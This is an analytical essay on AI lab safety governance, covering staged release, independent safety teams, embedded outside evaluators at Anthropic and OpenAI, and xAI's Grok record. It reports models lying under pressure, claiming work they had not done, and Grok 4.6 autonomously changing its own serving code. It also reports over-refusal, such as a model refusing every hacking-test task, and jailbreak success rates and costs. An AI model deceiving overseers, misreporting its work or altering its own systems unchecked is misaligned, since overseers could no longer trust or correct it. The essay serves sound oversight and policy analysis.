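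The safety rules also need review. In August 2026, OpenAI described its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Its new requirements vary with the level of risk. A lab that releases models every month could easily spend a year applying an outdated rule to them.

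### Staged release

A staged release lets the lab learn from real use before everyone has the model. If something goes wrong, the lab has fewer users to protect and can withdraw the model without breaking thousands of products. This suits a small lab because customers do some of the testing that its staff have no time for.

However, a first stage without serious incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose 1,000 early users have 20 conversations each without a serious incident. By a common rule in statistics, the true rate could still be as high as three incidents in 20,000 conversations. At that rate, ten million public conversations a day would lead to 1,500 incidents a day.

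Early users also give a lab very little information about how criminals might use the model, because the lab chooses customers it trusts and mostly sees how the model behaves with honest people. The lab has to use red teaming to test for criminal misuse before it opens access to everyone.

Staged release fails if access widens on a fixed date rather than when the evidence is good enough. The lab should decide beforehand which results would allow the next stage and which would stop it, and somebody has to read the monitoring reports. A fast schedule makes this hard. If a lab releases a model every month and keeps each one with early users for three weeks, the public has it for about a week before the next model is ready for early users. The lab then has to decide about the new model with only a few days' evidence of how the public used the last one.

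## Does a lab need its own safety team?

A lab that releases a model every month has to decide each time whether the new one is safe enough. It can organise the work behind those decisions in three ways. It can set up an internal team that tests each model and reports to someone other than the people who built it. It can make safety part of every engineer's job, so that whoever changes a model also checks the change. Or it can rely on outsiders, such as nonprofit evaluators and auditing firms.

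A separate safety team is hardest for a small lab to spare people for, because full tests of twelve models a year would occupy about a third of a staff of 50. Sharing the tests among all 50 would take just as much work, about 72 days a year per person. A better argument for sharing is that engineers who feel responsible for safety may build safer models.

### Musk's case against a safety department

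In February 2026, former xAI employees complained to The Verge about the company's attitude to safety. Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* reports that one called safety a "dead org" at xAI and another said there was "zero safety whatsoever". In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz says he posted some of these remarks on X and Musk replied.

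Musk wrote that "everyone's job is safety", as opposed to "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams, yet make the safest car and the safest rocket, and that NASA trusts SpaceX's Dragon most to fly astronauts.

There is a serious argument behind Musk's brief statement. The engineer who changes a model's training usually knows best what the change might break, while a separate tester has to learn it second-hand. Engineers may also take more risks if they expect a safety department to catch their mistakes. And a department that can't stop a launch may be worse than none, because customers and officials will trust its reports. These concerns matter even more for a lab of 50 people with about 18 working days per model, where a handover between departments could take several of those days.

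### Do Tesla and SpaceX manage without one?

Musk was wrong about SpaceX, which, as Mowshowitz points out, has a flight safety team and a mission assurance team. The Code of Federal Regulations' *System safety program* requires any company launching rockets under an American commercial licence to have a safety organisation with at least two positions. A mission director gives the final approval for each launch. A safety official, who has direct access to the director, can examine all of the company's ground and flight safety work and independently monitors whether the company follows the rules. The director must make sure the company addresses every concern the official raises.

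SpaceX must describe its safety organisation when it applies for a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *System Safety Program* (2021) guides applicants on how to comply. So the FAA can influence how SpaceX organises its safety work, as well as whether its rockets may fly.

The evidence on Tesla is weak on both sides. Mowshowitz notes that the company has an Environmental, Health and Safety team, but such teams usually deal with worker safety and pollution, not car design. He disputes Musk's claim that Tesla makes the safest car by reporting that three chatbots chose Mazda and one chose Volvo, which is hardly better evidence than Musk's word. Even if Musk is right, a carmaker can learn from decades of crashes, and the American government can order it to recall a dangerous model.

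NASA's own engineers reviewed SpaceX's designs and tests for years before the agency certified the Dragon spacecraft to carry astronauts in 2020, and NASA could have refused. Its trust in Dragon is therefore a poor argument for doing without independent checks. xAI has no comparable customer, and no American authority has to approve Grok before release.

The launch rules also require the operator to compare what happened on each flight with what its safety analysis assumed, and to resolve any inconsistency before the vehicle flies again. An AI lab could copy this rule, and would then have to explain any surprising behaviour in its last model before releasing the next one. If it couldn't do so within a month, it would have to delay the release.

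### What NASA learned from Columbia

Safety can come second even when everyone at a lab is responsible for it, because most of them have other goals too. An engineer who has worked on a model for months, and whose bonus depends on its launch, has a reason to read an unclear test result as good news. Even an honest engineer can bias the evaluation by asking for another test only when the result is bad.

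The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is the best-documented case of this problem. Shortly after launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. During the return to Earth, hot air entered the hole and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives as much weight to NASA's history and culture as to the foam. Foam had come off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, so managers saw it as a familiar problem. During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

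NASA was also in a hurry. It had promised Congress in 2001 that it would launch an important part of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and employees told investigators that the date put heavy pressure on the programme, according to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*. NASA had also cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, Warwick wrote in a FlightGlobal report on the findings. The board found a "broken safety culture" in which cost and schedule took priority over safety.

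The board had no confidence that NASA could fly the shuttle safely for more than a few years through "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone. It wanted an independent technical authority with complete control over the shuttle's technical requirements and over waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board also wanted an independent safety organisation with authority over safety staff at every level, according to its executive summary, published by Spaceflight Now.

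A worried engineer in a lab of 50 can walk over to the chief scientist's desk, so raising a concern is easier than it was in NASA's huge bureaucracy, but the chief scientist may want to release the model as much as anyone. The Columbia accident gives some support to Musk's case for abolishing the safety department, since NASA had safety staff and they did not prevent it. But the board that investigated the accident recommended giving safety staff more independence and power.

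### How much power does a safety team need?

A safety team that can only advise will change little when following its advice would be difficult. Managers who have announced a launch date can read the team's report and release the model anyway. Musk's phrase "no power" describes a real failure, and a lab would still have this problem if it hired a dozen testers without deciding who could stop a release.

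Turcotte's remark suggests that an AI lab's safety team needs power over the score that requires stronger safeguards. The people who train a model shouldn't set that score or be able to waive it. Suppose a lab has decided to add safeguards when a model scores 57% on a hacking test, and a new model scores 59% two days before launch. The product team will argue, perhaps correctly, that the difference is within the test's margin of error. Someone who gains nothing from the launch should decide whether to make an exception, and should write down the reason.

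In a lab of 50, the independent part of the safety work might take only three or four people. The launch rules require only one safety official per launch, and that person doesn't have to run all the tests. The lab's engineers could run most of them, while one senior person, with a few testers, chose the tests, checked a sample of the results and had the power to stop the release.

An internal safety team would still depend on whoever runs the company. If a founder can dismiss the safety lead on the morning of a launch, the lead's veto holds only while the founder tolerates it. A board could require its consent for such a dismissal, which would at least slow it down. Safety staff who hold shares in the lab also profit from a successful launch, so an internal team cannot be fully independent.

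SpaceX has since promised something close to what Musk dismissed, the internal safety team that the White House accord calls for, as Stan reports.

### How many people work on safety?

Figures for safety staff at frontier labs are rare and hard to compare. In August 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of future, more powerful AI, and only about 16 remained. That was less than 2% of OpenAI's staff of well over 1,000. The figure is old, and it leaves out people who worked on more immediate problems, such as misuse of ChatGPT. Mowshowitz gives no number for xAI, referring only to "the few people previously devoted to safety", who had all left by February 2026.

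It is more useful to know how many people at a lab can test a model before release, and whether any of them can stop the release, than what share of its staff work on safety, even if every lab published that share. A lab of 50 with five safety staff would have a higher share than a lab of 2,000 with 100, but it would have a twentieth of the people to do much the same tests.

### What outsiders can add

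Outside evaluators can bring skills that a small lab lacks, compare it with other labs and disagree with its managers at less risk to their careers than employees could. OpenAI has used them since GPT-4. Outside groups tested whether GPT-5 could deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks, among other things. OpenAI says these tests supplement those under its own framework.

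A second opinion on a lab's risk assessment can be valuable. For example, Anthropic concluded in an August 2026 report that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees about the risk, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company has an obvious interest in deciding that it hasn't reached such a threshold, and someone who read only Anthropic's report would have had little reason to question that judgment.

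Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do serious harm inside the company before anyone outside has used it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every use of the model, and testing the model alone cannot reveal gaps in those procedures.

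Apollo Research sells monitoring software and runs evaluations, so it has an interest in the answer, but the argument about timing is hard to dispute. That argument has led to embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company for weeks or months.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to get this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, desks and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require them to remove sensitive information in categories fixed beforehand, but it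 decides what falls into those categories.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the resulting pilot much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors, each with a limited task. The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

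Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest of these projects for which staff numbers are public, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, and whether OpenAI would notice if a model tried to do this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", but it can ask for more and will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

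In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and he thinks its role looks more like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the company's risks | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Sensitive material in fixed categories |
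| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Look for models that undermine control | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential material; staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests | Confidential material; any results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | Saved copies of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Confidential material |
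| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training | The models' inner workings | Confidential material |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction because dangerous behaviour may appear in those models first. Transluce will give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, so somebody with authority over the company will see them. A start-up whose board consists of its founders and investors would have no comparable committee to receive such findings.

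Anthropic's terms are broader, but they still let the company withhold important evidence the first time they were used. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and did so a week after its staff finished their work at the company. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been removed and to describe it in general terms.

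A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for METR's complete report. White refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Byrne, replied the same day, asking to see the complete report in confidence by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The request is reasonable, because fear of helping competitors is a much weaker reason to withhold evidence from a committee that can protect it than from the public.

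### Are there enough evaluators?

METR's assessment at Anthropic occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 140 person-days for one question at one company. If six labs each released a model every month and evaluators spent as much time on every release, they would need about 45 full-time people with rare skills. Each lab would also release two or three more models during an eleven-week assessment.

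Outsiders therefore can't assess every release in this depth, but they can assess a company's methods once or twice a year while its own staff test each model. METR tried something similar in early 2026, when it examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers companies and their internal models instead of particular launches. METR published the report in May, about two months after the assessment period ended, which is soon enough to judge a company's habits but too late to prevent a release in March.

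*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accounting firm with such ties to a client might have to give up the audit. METR's disagreement over the early-warning threshold suggests that it can still reach unwelcome conclusions, but Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic can send METR away and a bank can't do that to its regulator's examiners.

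Government support could change that. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could help with evaluators' funding, access and independence. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warns that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. Standard tests would also let a few evaluators cover more labs.

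Paying outside evaluators is less of a problem for a small lab than it might expect. METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, and OpenAI covers Transluce's compute costs but pays it no fee. A compute-rich lab can easily offer the same. Staff time is scarcer. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times, and at a lab of 50, six visiting evaluators would need help from the researchers preparing the next release. Evaluators would also have to choose the small lab over larger ones with more users, at a time when the accord's six signatories are looking for auditors of their own.

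### What a lab can't hand over

Even with good outside evaluators, the lab has to fix the model itself. An evaluator may find that a model lies about failed tasks, but someone who knows how the lab trained it has to trace the cause, change the training and check that nothing else broke. Outsiders can help with this, as Goodfire is doing at OpenAI. But an assessor who helped repair a model has a reason to find that the repair worked, so the lab needs someone else to check it.

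The decision to release a model has to stay inside the lab too. The lab earns the money from a launch and is responsible for any harm, while an outside assessor may have seen only part of the evidence. If managers could say that an evaluator had approved the model, each side might blame the other after an accident. A lab can strengthen the check by letting an outsider block a release, but it still needs a named person who decides to go ahead.

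A lab has the least time to ask for help during an incident. If a user publishes a jailbreak at three in the morning, someone with control over the lab's systems has to block it within hours. California gives a developer 24 hours to warn the authorities of an imminent danger to life. Keeping one person at work around the clock takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks, which is a lot for a small lab. But if its 50 engineers took turns being on call from home, each would be on call for about one week a year.

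Musk's principle works best here. The engineers who built the model are the right people to repair it in an emergency, and they may build the next one more carefully if they know that a fault could wake them up. But they should not decide alone whether a model is ready for release.

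## What is xAI's safety record?

xAI publishes far more about its safety tests than it did in its first two years, but it has released several models before the reports on them. Its two best-known failures, extremist posts in July 2025 and sexualised images in early 2026, came from Grok's use on X, Musk's social network. xAI's safety framework barely covers either kind of harm.

### Releases and system cards

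xAI released the first Grok in beta on 3 November 2023, according to *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI’s truth-first bet*. Grok 2 followed in August 2024 and Grok 3 in February 2025. xAI's regular series of system cards began with the Grok 4 card in August 2025, more than 21 months after the first release. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) traces one of the series' standard tests, which measures whether a model will help with serious crimes, to the Grok 4 card.

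For seven of its main releases since then, the dates compare as follows:

| Model | Release | Date on the system card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Six weeks |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (beta) | 7 April 2026 | Seven weeks |
| Grok 4.5 | 9 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Five days |
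| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None, but disputed |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Listed on a launch page | Apparently none |

After the long delay with Grok 4, xAI did better for the rest of 2025. It also issued the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) for a programming model, testing refusals and behaviour on the final version and dangerous abilities on a nearly finished one. In its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI acknowledged that its earlier refusal tests had used only English prompts, so its published scores for Grok 4 didn't cover people who wrote in other languages.

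The delay happened again with xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which is dated seven weeks after people could first use a beta of the model. The card covers weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. Outside evaluators took part, but they tested an early snapshot, so their results may not hold for the version that most people used.

Grok 4.5 was the company's first release after its stock-market listing, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) gave 9 July as the date for public access. Forkast, a technology news site, criticised the company for launching without a card when OpenAI had documented how GPT-5.6 sometimes claimed work it hadn't done. The software developer Osmani praised Grok 4.5's engineering but wanted to see its safeguards published. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July. (SpaceXAI is the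 trading name that xAI adopted that month.)

A five-day delay is much better than a six-week one, but by then California's SB 53 had taken effect, and it requires such reports by release day. If the card was the company's only report on Grok 4.5, it missed that deadline. However, SpaceXAI may have published the required information elsewhere on its website, and the state would have to prove a violation.

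Sources conflict on whether SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 with a model card. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026), published the day after the launch, criticized SpaceXAI for again releasing a model without one. But SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated the day of the launch. Forkast may have missed the card, or SpaceXAI may have published it slightly after that date. The company revised the card on 17 August, so any delay was short.

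*Introducing Grok 4.7*, the launch page from SpaceX's coding company, Cursor, lists an official card for the model with capability benchmarks and safeguard evaluations. SpaceXAI therefore seems to have made cards a normal part of its launches by autumn 2026.

### The dispute over Grok 4

When xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, researchers at two rival labs publicly criticised the company. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called its handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their release practices, but argued that they at least tested their models before release and documented the findings.

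Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not published any results, so outsiders could not verify his claim.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published in August, supports Hendrycks's claim that the tests existed. It covers potential for abuse, worrying behaviour such as deception, and abilities that could help with weapons or hacking. However, it doesn't show how much of this testing xAI had finished by 9 July, and it includes no radiological or nuclear tests.

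Barak and Marks worked for competitors, but their complaint about documentation was justified. Grok 4 performed at expert level in biology. Other researchers and officials need to know about results like this at launch, but for six weeks they couldn't see it or check whether the safeguards were strong enough for a model with that ability.

### A new model every month

On 28 June 2026, Musk announced that the company would release models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Training from scratch means building a new base model, the product of the first long stage of training, instead of improving an existing one. This usually takes much longer than a month, so a lab can release a new base model every month only if it trains several at once. xAI had enough chips to try this. In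 April, Musk said that Colossus II was training seven models at the same time.

SpaceXAI partly followed the plan for about three months. It built Grok 4.5 on a base model that had finished training in May and had 1.5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Grok 4.6 came 34 days later. It belonged to the same family, and its engineers had mainly trained it for longer, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Grok 4.7 followed 40 days after that, with a new, larger base model.

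The releases then stopped, and Grok 4.8 had only just entered reinforcement learning on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). It was still in beta on 7 December, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). xAI released a model with a new base in two of the five months from July to November. Musk had planned Grok 5 for the first quarter of 2026, but it had not appeared either, and in November he thought it might need another two or three months.

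A shortage of chips doesn't seem to explain the delay. Musk named a rewrite of the company's software as one reason. According to 新智元, the rewrite took six to eight months and drew in engineers from SpaceX's Starlink and Starship programmes. EconoTimes reports that the company also extensively revised its fine-tuning data. So work by skilled people was the slowest part even of building models, where abundant compute should help most.

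Outsiders had little time to give feedback before Grok 4.5 launched. Musk announced the private beta at SpaceX and Tesla 11 days before the public release. SpaceXAI could have tested for the European code's 20 business days by starting in late May, when the base model was ready, but reinforcement learning was still changing the model a month later.

The type of release matters as well as the pace. Because Grok 4.6 was an extension of Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI could compare the two on each test to find anything that had become worse. It would have lost that advantage under Musk's plan for a new base model every month.

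The commercial pressure is unlikely to ease. In August 2026, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.

### What the 2026 cards tested

The model cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 are detailed. SpaceXAI reports results for hacking, biology, chemistry, jailbreaks, child safety, self-harm and honesty, mostly on the final version of each model. It took the right approach to safeguards, testing dangerous abilities without them where possible and refusals with them in place.

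In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI also compares the model with its predecessor. Lower figures are better in all of these tests:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard jailbreaks that worked | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Harmful or dual-use hacking requests answered | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Harmful requests answered, in six languages | 1.10% | 0.93% |
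| Failures in conversations about self-harm | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Lies under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Answers with invented facts | 0.98% | 1.7% |

Grok 4.6 did better on three of these tests and worse on four. SpaceXAI deserves credit for publishing the worse results, since a lab that wanted only good publicity would have left them out. But five days after the launch, it had to correct the results for hacking requests, self-harm and lying. Three wrong safety results suggest that nobody had checked the figures carefully before the release, although mistakes are normal in a 40-page document and OpenAI also corrected its card for Astra.

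The models' relative hacking scores depended heavily on the test method. For the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI used CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. Grok 4.5 scored 80.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 73.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored zero because it refused every task. A month later, SpaceXAI used figures that its rivals had measured without safeguards. In that comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, Grok 4.5 scored 79.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. Readers of the first card couldn't have known that the three models were about equally capable.

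Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on a test of practical virology. The test's creators found that expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties. SpaceXAI nevertheless writes that the model falls below its framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge that could serve both research and weapons. The December 2025 version of the framework has no numerical threshold for knowledge, so outsiders can't tell what score would have been too high. Its only limit for biology and chemistry is on how often a model answers restricted questions.

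The largest gap is in alignment tests. SpaceXAI sells Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 as agents that can work alone for hours, but its section on Grok 4.6's behaviour contains only two tests, one for lying under pressure and one for agreeing with users who are wrong. Neither would reveal whether an agent exceeds its instructions, tampers with a test or hides what it did. The Grok 4.5 card included a test of whether the model claimed work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 gave an honest account 84% of the time, more often than the rivals tested, but SpaceXAI left this test out of the Grok 4.6 card.

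These tests matter because the company already lets Grok work on its own systems. In one trial, an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to make itself run faster. It tried 297 changes and proposed seven, three of which are now used in the public service. SpaceXAI presents this as a strength, under the heading "R&D enablement". Anthropic treats the same ability as a possible catastrophic risk and has an early-warning threshold for it. SpaceXAI could reasonably disagree about how serious the risk is, but it doesn't explain in either card how it would notice if the model made a harmful change to the code.

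### How strong are the safeguards?

*SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI claimed record results for Grok 4.7's safeguards on two tests. One covers malicious biology requests and the other, HackerBench, covers hacking.

The hacking record is weak evidence because HackerBench is SpaceXAI's own test. The company chose the requests and decided which ones a model should refuse. The test's results also look odd beside the CyberGym figures. Opus 4.8 refused every CyberGym task, but SpaceXAI reports that Opus complied with 22.8% of the harmful requests in HackerBench, about three times Grok 4.5's rate. A model can refuse most hacking requests of one type and comply with many of another, so a lab can easily end up with a test that favours its own rules.

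The biology claim has better support because an outside company, LatchBio, created the test. LatchBio had already examined Grok 4.6, and SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 was the best model tested at refusing disguised hazardous tasks while still completing routine work. Doing both is hard, since a model can score well on refusals just by turning away legitimate biologists.

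LatchBio also found that nearly all of these refusals came from the model's own reasoning, while other developers relied mostly on separate filters. This probably explains why Grok could distinguish between similar requests so well. It is also a weakness, because if someone persuades the model to comply, there may be no other safeguard to stop them. SpaceXAI describes its safeguards as layered, but it adds filters on only some of the services that offer Grok 4.6.

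An independent test of Grok 4.5 produced a much worse result. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI measured what an attacker would have to spend to find a working jailbreak. The cost varied more than a hundredfold among four models. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break, at less than $100 for an attack that worked in every field tested, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks.

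This is compatible with SpaceXAI's report that only 0.73% of jailbreaks worked on the same model, because SpaceXAI measured the average success rate of a large collection of attacks. A real attacker needs only one that works. Even at a 0.73% success rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The cost of the first success is therefore the more realistic measure for a criminal.

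Grok 4.6 resisted SpaceXAI's standard jailbreaks far better than Grok 4.5 did, so the company may have fixed some of the problem within a month. But Grok 4.6's worse result on StrongREJECT suggests the improvement didn't extend to every kind of attack.

### The December 2025 framework

xAI promised in February 2025 to finish its first safety framework within three months, but did not publish it until August, on the same day as the Grok 4 card. It updated the framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect.

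The updated framework covers malicious use and loss of control, and is strongest on biological and chemical weapons. xAI worked with outside specialists, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, to identify where an attacker would most need help, such as getting round controls on restricted supplies. It then uses filters to screen for conversations about those narrow topics. For nuclear weapons, xAI relies on governments' strict control of the materials, which is reasonable because nobody can build a nuclear bomb from instructions alone.

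xAI was still looking for similar points at which to intervene against hacking. It has since gone further than this document and, as SpaceXAI, now describes extra controls on hacking requests to Grok.

xAI's limit on dishonesty, a rate below 50% on the MASK test, is too loose to affect any decision. Grok 4.6's dishonesty rate on a modified version of that test was almost three times Grok 4.5's, but it would have to rise another 26-fold to reach the limit. A limit based on change would be more useful, such as requiring an investigation whenever the rate doubles from one model to the next.

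The framework is also vague about who decides whether to release a model. xAI assigns "risk owners" to reduce particular risks, check that staff follow the framework and watch for incidents, but it doesn't give any named person or committee the power to stop a release. It promises to "balance various factors" when deciding whether to deploy a model, and says the benefits may outweigh a risk found in testing. Some flexibility is sensible, but without a named decision-maker, nobody has to explain why xAI disregarded a bad test result.

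xAI makes an unusual argument about monitoring. Because Grok answers people publicly on X, anyone can see its mistakes and complain, and xAI can respond quickly. The July 2025 posts showed both sides of this. Users noticed the problem within hours, but only because Grok was already publishing it to a huge audience.

### The extremist posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, the day before Grok 4's launch, the Grok account on X praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted posts and, a few days later, apologised. The company blamed a change to the software that passed instructions to the account, and said the underlying model was not at fault. The change had been live for about 16 hours. The instructions told Grok to match the tone of the posts it answered and not to worry about offending politically correct people. When users wrote extremist posts, Grok imitated them. xAI removed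 the faulty code and the instructions.

This most likely reached the public because xAI had weak controls on changes to Grok's instructions. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised to stop employees from making such changes without review. Less than two months later, another change to the instructions caused a worse failure. Either nobody reviewed that change properly, or the reviewers didn't test it on hostile posts, which are common on X.

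Policy also contributed to the failure, since Musk wanted Grok to be less politically correct than its rivals and the faulty instructions reflected that aim. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* notes that Grok 4 was designed to challenge conventional wisdom, partly by giving weight to posts on X, including Musk's. A lab can choose that style, but it then needs to test where the style becomes abusive. There is little evidence that a staff shortage or the approaching launch caused the failure, though a team preparing a major release has less time to review small changes.

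This incident shows a limit of system cards, since a lab can test a model thoroughly and still cause harm by later changing a few lines of its instructions. Rerunning a standard set of hostile prompts after every such change would take a lab with xAI's compute a few minutes.

### The sexualised images of early 2026

The second failure was much larger and lasted longer. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

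On 9 January 2026, the company restricted Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. Critics objected that this turned the abuse into a paid feature. About five days later, X announced that it would stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and would block such images elsewhere in Grok in jurisdictions where they were illegal.

Regulators acted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. California's Attorney General began an investigation two days later and then sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms.

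Deliberate policy best explains this failure. In 2025, xAI launched an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting for sexual content, which most of its rivals didn't allow. It then let users publicly edit other people's photographs without the consent of the people in them. The danger was easy to foresee, because apps that "undress" people in photographs had already caused scandals in schools. Once the abuse was obvious, the company first limited the feature to subscribers and only later blocked the worst uses. If the cause had been an accidental software change, xAI would probably have undone it within a day.

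Understaffing may have made things worse. CNN reported in January that three people who worked on safety at xAI, including the head of product safety, had announced their departures in the preceding weeks. They might not have prevented the abuse even if they had stayed, particularly if Musk opposed tighter restrictions.

Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, found problems beyond edited photographs. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 22 January, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" and criticised its age checks and content moderation. The group's testers examined Grok's mobile app, website and account on X. Apple's app store offered the app to users aged 13 and over.

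SpaceXAI's later model cards don't show whether it has solved these problems. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 answered none of the requests in the company's child-safety test, which is an excellent result. But at launch SpaceXAI offered these models mainly to programmers and businesses, and they produce only text, so the test doesn't cover Grok's image tools.

### Departures and former employees' claims

The wave of departures from xAI in 2026 is a particular problem for safety work because experienced testers know which results are unusual and which old faults tend to return. A new employee can read the previous model card but won't know what it left out.

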